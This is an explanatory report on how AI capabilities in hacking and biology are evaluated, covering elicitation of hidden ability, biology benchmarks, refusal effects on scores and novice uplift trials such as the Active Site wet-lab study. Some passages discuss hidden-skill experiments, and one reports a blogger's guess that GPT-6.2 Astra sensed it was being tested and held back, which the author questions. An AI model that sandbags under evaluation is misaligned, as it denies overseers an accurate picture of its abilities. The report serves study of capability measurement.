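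OpenAI may have missed some ability in both hacking and biology. Its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools were fairly simple. In biology, Wallace and colleagues suggest that further training on large amounts of text might have added knowledge that their method could not. Even so, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers concluded the specially trained model did not reach the company's High threshold in either domain.

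That conclusion applies to one model, gpt-oss, from August 2025. Finke and colleagues cite a later report that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The small gains for gpt-oss don't show how much ability evaluators would miss in a model like Mythos Preview.

METR's guidelines for elicitation help explain why some missed ability has little to do with checkability. They distinguish spurious failures, which a little training or a repair to the tools should fix, from real ones, which have no obvious remedy. According to METR, an attentive non-expert should be able to spot spurious failures, such as refusals and cut-off instructions, in a model's behaviour. Only an expert would notice that a model has misunderstood a technical idea, so poor checkability should mainly make the real failures harder to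 work on.

METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether its categories of failure are reliable. OpenAI's hacking results suggest that they sometimes aren't. METR lists giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, but OpenAI names giving up too soon and guessing among its model's common problems, even after training the model on hundreds of exercises.

### Training without trusted answers

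Canavan and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried without a full answer key was reliable. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Adding punctuation or changing the tense usually lowered accuracy much less. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually accurate, nearly all the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.

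Their attempt to detect malicious computer commands was more encouraging. On the scale they used, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, methods that learned from those examples scored no higher than 0.75. A method trained only to judge which of two numbers was larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on an easy task did transfer, but how well depended heavily on the model.

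The methods were also poor at distinguishing questions that had a factual answer from those that didn't. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions and found that the methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the mathematics. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

Written rubrics may offer a middle course. An expert lists the points a good answer should contain, and a language model marks each answer against the list. OpenAI graded its long-form biology test this way. Developers can also use the marks as a reward in training, so one day of an expert's work could provide thousands of them. Yin and colleagues' chat experiment showed that a model trained on human preferences can provide such marks without a list, and researchers have also used such models to make political messages more persuasive.

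None of these hidden-skill experiments trained a model on rubric marks. The closest evidence comes from Greenblatt and colleagues' task of explaining faulty code, in which a program accepted an explanation if its meaning was close enough to that of a reference explanation. Training on those verdicts recovered most of the hidden performance, which suggests that an inexact grader can be good enough. But the final score used the same measure, so the experiment can't show how many accepted explanations were right.

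That is a serious problem for rubrics too. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but not more accurate. A model trained on a biology rubric might learn to write plans that mention all the expected points but would fail in the laboratory. Its score would rise, and evaluators would miss less of what the rubric measures, but they still wouldn't know how much of the improvement would carry over to real experiments. Rubrics could therefore narrow the training gap between domains while making written scores a worse guide to real ability.

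### Whether evaluators miss more where checking is harder

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. OpenAI's study is the closest because it trained the same model in two domains, but differences in refusals, tools and earlier training could explain the larger gains in biology. The password experiments isolate the effect of feedback better. When the task was held fixed, good examples generally worked better than poor ones, and verdicts alone worked only if the model sometimes succeeded. These experiments support the idea that evaluators miss more ability when they have worse feedback, but all the tasks had answers that a program could check, so the claim that scores in biology or persuasion are especially low is an inference from those tasks.

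Researchers could run a direct test using harmless laboratory protocols with known outcomes. They could give two teams the same model, tools and time to improve the model's predictions of those outcomes, but tell only one team whether each practice answer was right. The difference between the teams' scores on a new set of protocols would show how much ability evaluators miss when they can't check answers. Repeating the test with software tasks, and withholding the automatic grader from one team, would show whether evaluators miss more in one domain than in the other.

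Outsiders could also gather evidence by revisiting existing evaluations. METR recommends having a second team try to beat the first team's score. However, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that further improvement is always possible and calls the appropriate amount of effort an open question. A fair comparison between biology and hacking would need to set that amount in advance.

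Published results are difficult to compare because many papers don't describe how they drew out the model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of the full papers it could check that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21% said whether that mode was on. Only 18% of full papers gave the evaluation date. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, by about 10 points on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a known score, the typical gap was only 3.5 points, so some of the 10-point gap may come from estimated dates or from differences between the papers. The audit did not cover developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities, which may report their settings more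 fully.

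## Biology tests on screen and what was inferred from them

Much of the published evidence on biological risk comes from questions that a model answers on screen. Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers' biology testing in June 2025 and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They knew of no published biology tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. These shares are now well over a year old and don't show how much weight a developer gave each test.

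Question sets are useful because developers can put the same questions to every new model and compare the scores, and outsiders can read sample questions to get an idea of what a score means. Ho and Berg found that developers described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to tell what those tests measured.

### How biology became a written exam

Researchers have complained about knowledge tests for years, but they have mostly replaced them with harder written tests. In *LAB-Bench*, Rodriques (2024) wrote that most tests of AI in science measured knowledge. His organisation, FutureHouse, released 2,457 questions in eight categories to measure whether models could do the work of research, on tasks such as reading figures and designing protocols. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues make a similar complaint about biology tests and offer 750 tasks written by experts.

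One part of LAB-Bench tests whether a model can identify a mistake planted in a published protocol. OpenAI used the same technique to train gpt-oss. Ho and Berg doubt that planted mistakes resemble the ones people make in laboratories, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They are more critical of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, another common test set, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz.

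In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology question sets. By mid-2025, they scored clearly above experts on most sets and close to full marks on many. When scores are that high, a question set can no longer distinguish a somewhat better model from a much better one. Ho and Berg named one exception among the three most common sets, the Virology Capabilities Test.

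### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, often with images. SecureBio wanted questions that drew on tacit knowledge and that people could not answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms.

Strict scoring partly explains the low expert average of 22%. To get a question right, the respondent must identify all the true statements in a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used lists of 4 to 10 statements for this test and several others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵), assuming the judgements are independent. Raising that accuracy to 85% doubles the score to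 44%. The strict marking makes sense because one bad instruction can ruin an experiment, but it also means that a model with twice an expert's score may be only moderately better at judging each statement.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialisms. Scores on similar tests have kept rising. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of its four knowledge benchmarks.

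Models can almost certainly answer hard written questions about virology. It is less clear how much this would help someone in a laboratory, partly because the test questions already describe the failed experiment, give the relevant details and list possible explanations. A novice would have to notice the failure and describe it before a model could help, and would not have a list that was sure to include the right explanation.

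### How refusals and tools change a score

Two versions of one OpenAI model show how much refusals can lower a biology score. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved life-science organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the two have the same weights, and that Rosalind had no extra training but refuses fewer questions. OpenAI tested both models' knowledge of biological risk, using each model's most common answer from 32 attempts.

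| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |

The 15-point gap can't reflect a difference in knowledge, since the weights are identical. OpenAI treats 80% on this test as an indication of High capability. Rosalind falls just short of that, but reaches 85.0% when OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. The model probably wouldn't have answered every refused question correctly, but 85.0% is a sensible upper limit for a test meant to rule out danger.

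Differences in tool access can also distort comparisons between models. On the day it released Rosalind, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on another SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been able to search the web, while the models it was compared with had not. Evaluators don't need a laboratory to find or fix this problem or the one with gpt-oss.

### Novices with models and models alone

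Zhang and colleagues studied whether models helped people answer such questions better. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and worked through written questions over two months, alternating between tasks where they could use language models and tasks where they had only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long task, either with models or without.

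The written questions came from six sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The other two sets contained the long tasks, such as designing a virology experiment and writing code for biological work, and people had up to 13 hours for the longest. People in the model group could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

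Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). How much that matters in practice depends on the starting point. For example, rises from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% are both roughly fourfold, but only the second would make the novice usually right. If the figure is a simple ratio of success rates, novices without models must have averaged below about 24%, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. The biggest improvement on any single test was about fourfold, slightly less than the overall figure, which suggests that figure depends partly on how the researchers combined the tests.

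Experts who used the internet but not models had scores on four of the question sets, and novices with models beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers meant to give the novices ample time. Some of the novices' advantage may therefore come from the extra time.

The models often did better on their own than novices did with their help. The researchers gave each model the written questions in a plain prompt with no worked examples, which is very little elicitation. Novices could talk to several models for as long as they liked, but their answers were still often worse. In the earlier formula, the share of ability that these users brought out (a) was smaller than the share that a simple test brought out (e). A score for the model alone would therefore overstate what these novices could do with it, even on written questions that involve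 no lab work.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor use of the models, and the difficulty of checking answers probably contributed. When two models disagree about a virology question, a novice has little basis for choosing between them. The same problem arises in the lab. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models had often given novices incorrect advice. But on a written test, a novice could close most of the gap by copying the best model's answer. Future users may learn to do that, so the gap could shrink quickly without any improvement in the models.

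The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. For the virology design task, the researchers gave the key scientific paper to every novice but not to the models. This probably reduced the benefit of using a model, and it makes the comparison with models working alone less fair. Most participants who answered written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a serious purpose. But some participants had experience testing language models, and an ordinary novice might use them less well. Safeguards made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve both research and harm.

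The results support parts of both arguments about measured risk. Models with high biology scores gave people large uplift on biology questions, so it would be wrong to assume that they help only experts. But the uplift was smaller than the models' own scores suggested, and every task was done on a screen.

### Written plans

A written plan tests more than separate questions do because its steps have to fit together. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, people worked on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and evaluators scored the plans against a rubric. Ho and Berg think the trial may have covered some practical obstacles that question sets ignore, such as getting access to equipment, but Anthropic had published too little about it for them to be sure.

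They also had trouble making sense of Anthropic's threshold. The company defined uplift relative to a score of 25% for people with only the internet, and it appeared to treat a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, so no model could have reached the threshold if the scale stopped at 100%. The scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic did not say so. The result nevertheless contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

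Zhang and colleagues add that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes only 8 to 10. With ten people split into two equal groups, one person scoring 80% instead of 20% raises their group's average by 12 percentage points.

A plan can earn 80% of the marks and have no chance of working if the missing 20% includes an essential step. A larger trial would not fix this problem with average scores. Experts could instead report how many plans they consider workable from beginning to end, which is closer to what an attacker needs. They could still overestimate or underestimate that number, because nobody has tried the plans in a laboratory. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

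### Tests closer to laboratory work

Some newer tests use the messy evidence that laboratories produce. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

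DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the remaining mistakes were basic. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two band patterns in a test of bacterial colonies but mixed up which was which, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies on a plate and counted empty spots as colonies, which made its total about 12% too high. An experienced technician would probably catch such errors, but a novice relying on the model might not, and would carry the wrong colony into the next step.

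Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder for models than interpreting the results of the last one. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a separate test from FutureHouse's, contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. The model sees the evidence that scientists had at a certain point and must commit to a next step. The researchers grade that step against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

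Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints improved the models' choices, which they take as a sign that the models already had the knowledge. This looks like clear under-elicitation in a hard-to-check domain, although the researchers could write a useful hint because they knew what the laboratory had decided. A novice would not know what to hint at and so would not bring out that knowledge, while an expert might do so without trying. The absolute scores also need some caution, because the researchers reworked tasks that a model passed too easily, which lowers scores by design, and because a model loses marks for choosing a good experiment that the laboratory did not run.

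OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, which Turner quotes at length, describes another way to get reliable answers without waiting for a laboratory. For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Because the experiments have already been done, a program can grade the estimate immediately. But such results are scarce. With only 21, a few lucky or unlucky predictions could change a model's score considerably, and a result stops being useful for testing once its owner publishes it and models can learn from it.

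The same card includes a simulated laboratory project, by an outside group called Sequitur Research, that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design tests to check the results. It also had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes, with no further guidance once it had started. The simulation gave it an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

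Chemistry experiments give some idea of how far to trust simulations. DeepTech describes a project, AI Scientists' Last Exam, in which researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments. In some tasks, the models proposed recipes for solutions of a target colour, and machines mixed and measured the solutions. GPT-5.5's score for finding good recipes was 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. None of the 54 runs in the hardest set of recipe tasks met the strict target.

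Machines did all the handling, so a lack of manual skill can't explain the drop. The team had also chosen cheap, fast and repeatable chemistry, which should have made it easier for models to learn from each attempt. In most of these tasks, the models had 12 attempts and had to deal with measurement noise and equipment errors. Mixing coloured liquids is very different from virology, and the size of the gap depends on how strictly the team scored the results. Still, the drop shows that a model can lose most of its score when it moves from a simulation to real equipment, even if the task requires no tacit knowledge.

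Biology test results for GPT-6.2 Astra differed between evaluators. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on OpenAI's High-level tests were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's, while Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Two leading experts in pandemic science also tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without the usual restrictions, and judged it weak at combining known concepts creatively. OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialised knowledge might. Their verdict is therefore much better evidence of what that kind of user could get from the model than of what an expert who works hard to draw ideas out could get.

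thezvi's best guess is that the model sensed it was under test and held back, whether or not it did so deliberately. That is possible, since OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But the tests measure different skills and some are small, so they could easily disagree without any sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' investigators suspected an honest model on similar grounds. Rerunning the tests after a little extra training would be a better check than comparing scores.

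### From a virology score to a forecast of deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed experts in biology and biosecurity, along with experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to suppose that a model had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

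Most of the experts expected models to take until after 2030 to reach that level, but tests after the survey found that o3 had already done so. The experts' answers don't imply that this made the risk five times as high, because part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect other changes they expected by then. Someone who expects a model to pass the test in the 2030s will imagine a world where models are also better at planning, more widely available and more useful in laboratories. Most of those changes had not yet happened when o3 reached the score.

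The experts also had to guess how much of a model's success on written questions would carry over to making a virus, because no large trial with novices in a laboratory had reported results. Experts who expected more of it to carry over would give higher forecasts. The forecasts are useful evidence of how seriously specialists took the test, but they aren't evidence that the test predicts real danger, because the experts had to assume how well it does so before they could give a number.

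## Trials in which novices did the laboratory work

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey had to guess how much of a model's virology score would carry over to a laboratory. In February 2026, the research nonprofit Active Site published the largest public trial on that question. Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks of laboratory work, let about half of them use language models, and measured how many could do the work.

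### Why knowledge might not be enough

People who doubt that language models make biological attacks much easier often point to tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think this barrier is weaker than it looks. They describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is judgement that experts could write down but often haven't. The second is muscle memory, which is hard to put into words. The third is held by groups whose members have learned to work together.

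Part of the argument comes from research on weapons programmes, including the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which Jia and colleagues cite for the "tricks of the trade" that an obscure protocol requires. A programme can have money, equipment and the published method and still fail because nobody on its staff has learned those tricks. A beginner working alone would be worse off, with no practice and no colleagues to learn from. On this view, a model that does well on virology questions supplies the knowledge that was already easiest to get.

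In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that making a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for the best. The article adds that a textbook can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. Other obstacles have little to do with laboratory skill. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step". An attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

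If the argument about tacit knowledge is right, beginners with a good model should do little better in a laboratory than beginners without one, even when the model's advice is correct. But beginners might also fail because the advice is wrong, and that would not be evidence about tacit knowledge. A trial that only counts successes can't distinguish these explanations.

### How the Active Site trial worked

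Earlier hands-on studies were too small to settle much. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to get bacteria to produce a protein, some with an AI reasoning model and the others with only the internet. The results slightly favoured the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a study this small, even a large difference could be due to chance. Suppose four of five people succeed with the model and one of five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 10% of the time.

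*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's much larger trial. Righetti, who had imagined an even more demanding experiment in 2024, was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

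Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological sciences. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The trial then ran for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

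The model group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, so classifiers can't explain a poor result.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because together they model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. These were keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into two larger molecules (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Staff told participants only what to achieve, so participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included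 irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them. The table also includes the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many participants to recruit.

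| Task | With models | Internet only | Assumed beforehand, with models | Assumed beforehand, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | – | – |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 58% | 53% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 85.5% | 58.5% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 63% | 42% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 18.8% |

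The result is too imprecise to show that models made no difference. On the main outcome, the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The trial is much better evidence against the huge effect its planners had allowed for than against a moderate one.

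Cell culture gave the clearest sign that models helped. The model group's success rate was about 13 percentage points higher, and its members succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a test that looked only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, with success rates of 79.7% in the model group and 62.5% in the control group. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so one significant result is fairly weak evidence.

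The result is still surprising if the tacit-knowledge argument is right. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so we might expect written advice to help little. The model group did slightly worse at cloning, where the planners had expected models to help most. Cloning includes a step that someone can do entirely on a computer.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the last step of cloning. These steps aren't separate pieces of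 evidence, because someone who gets far through a task counts towards every step along the way. A modest early advantage can therefore show up in many steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The trial gives little support for assuming that small gains compound across tasks the way they did in the earlier 20-step example. If success at each core task were independent, the rates in the table would imply that 2% of the model group and 1.2% of the internet group completed all three. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. One reason is that participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Even allowing for that, the same few people seem to have done well at several tasks. A model that helps someone else get through cell culture won't raise the completion rate if that person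 then fails at cloning.

All these success rates are probably higher than a beginner working alone would achieve. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and let people attempt virus production without using the DNA they had assembled. This help doesn't necessarily exaggerate uplift, because a model might also have helped people with the obstacles that Active Site removed.

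### What forecasters expected

During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the trial's main result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the three groups' predictions.

| | Internet only | With models |
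|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both actual success rates. But their medians imply that models would raise success by only a third, which is closer to the later estimate of a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. These ratios are rough because they compare separate medians, and few virologists took part. Still, the virologists' main mistake seems to have been expecting beginners to do much better than they did.

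Experts in the institute's earlier survey had made the opposite mistake, expecting models to match top virologists on a written test years later than they did. Specialists can evidently underestimate how quickly models' scores will rise and overestimate how much a high-scoring model will help a beginner. A biosecurity forecast that depends on both judgements could be wrong in either direction.

The results changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak (including accidents) in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

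Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a 2026 repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without them. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, which is reasonable if many other obstacles remain.

After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected a repeat trial in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with models, and one in 2030 to find 11%. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range reflects agreement among forecasters more than precision, since in a group of 77 the only result inside it is five people succeeding.

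### How beginners used the models

Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of them never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach some laboratory skills better than text does.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the change probably reflects disappointment with the models more than the difficulty of the work.

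People who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This comparison could hide a real benefit from better use, because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose cells are thriving. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving a randomly chosen group much more training in using the models.

Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners have trouble recognising such answers, even outside the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, according to the same article, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In the earlier formula, the share of ability that beginners bring out (a) is therefore low even before transfer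 to the laboratory (t) is counted, and the trial measured a and t together.

### Where the cloning task went wrong

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tried to distinguish the effects of bad advice from those of poor laboratory skill. They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the computational part of the cloning task. Each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Anyone who compared the sequences carefully could work out the answer without doing any laboratory work.

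In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to succeed. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the lab work, as the tacit-knowledge argument would predict.

But many of those 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks recorded which pieces they used. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

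The counts give a different picture of the 65 people in the model group who failed the task:

- 17 never requested materials
- 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt
- 17 had a workable plan in their last attempt but still failed

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied 12 of 56 (21%). Hands-on work was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the 29 failed, but it stopped fewer people than the published figures had suggested.

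Rodriguez and colleagues say that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues also saw them recommend wrong sequences and materials. But the new counts record what people did, and a beginner can choose badly without a model's help. The counts also cover only the final attempt. Someone might have started with the right pieces, spoiled the experiment through clumsy handling, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to the wrong pieces. This would count as a planning failure in the recount, even though the first mistake was in carrying out the experiment.

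The 41% may not apply to everyone else either, because people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful or better at biology, and they might have been better at laboratory work too. Rodriguez and colleagues also did the recount after the trial's results were public, and they present 41% as an upper figure.

A more basic problem is that the recount covers only the model group. About 18% of the internet group completed the cloning task, slightly more than in the model group. If the internet group chose the wrong pieces just as often, then the models were no better than a web search at this step, but their bad advice would not explain why the two groups did about equally well. A recount for the internet group could show whether the models misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly.

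By a rough estimate, perfect advice on this one choice might have doubled the share of the model group that completed the task. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the group's 77 people would have completed it. That is 32%, nearly twice the internet group's rate. The main outcome would have improved less. Only about 14 people in the model group produced the virus, so at most 18% of the group could have completed all three core tasks unless virus production also improved.

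### Whether newer models would help more

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in 2025, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement may be as important as the first, because beginners write many bad prompts. If a model can answer a vague question well, the user needs less skill to get useful information from it. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

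Testing a newer model on the old mistakes is much cheaper than running a new trial, and a grader can check the answers because the correct pieces of DNA are known. But this tests only the advice. Participants who got a better first answer would have asked different questions and run into different problems, so the comparison can't show how many of them would have finished.

Newer models still struggle with complete cloning projects. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests them on designing such projects and writing protocols for them. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 30.6%, and passed 27.0% of the protocol tasks. With ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, it solved 36 at least once. But a beginner who can't tell which of the ten protocols are right still has only about a 27% chance of picking a good one.

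The models could handle many of the individual operations but might leave out an essential control, a comparison that shows whether an experiment has worked. Missing knowledge rarely caused the failures. *BenchBench-Cloning* describes current systems as "convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them." Torres saw something similar in 2025.

These findings can both be true, because choosing from 17 pieces of DNA is a much narrower task than designing a whole project. Models may have become reliable at the first while remaining unreliable at the second. The task in the Active Site trial was somewhere in between, since participants knew what they had to produce but had to work out how. The evidence suggests that 2026 models provide more uplift than 2025 models, but it doesn't show how much more. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models.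 The automated chemistry project described earlier used real equipment, but machines did the handling, so it doesn't show how much the models would help a person.

### How quickly people can learn laboratory work

Jia and colleagues argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind of skill.

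| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping work sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common problems that have documented solutions | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

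They accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the list is a real barrier, but say that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error. They note that 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a biological engineering contest, and that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

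Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but students usually have teachers, who can spot a mistake before it ruins weeks of work. The Active Site trial is better evidence about people working alone. More than three quarters of the internet group learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half kept cells alive long enough to pass. Hong and colleagues say that the cell culture result challenges the assumption that such skills require a mentor, although it was close to the 53% they had used in planning.

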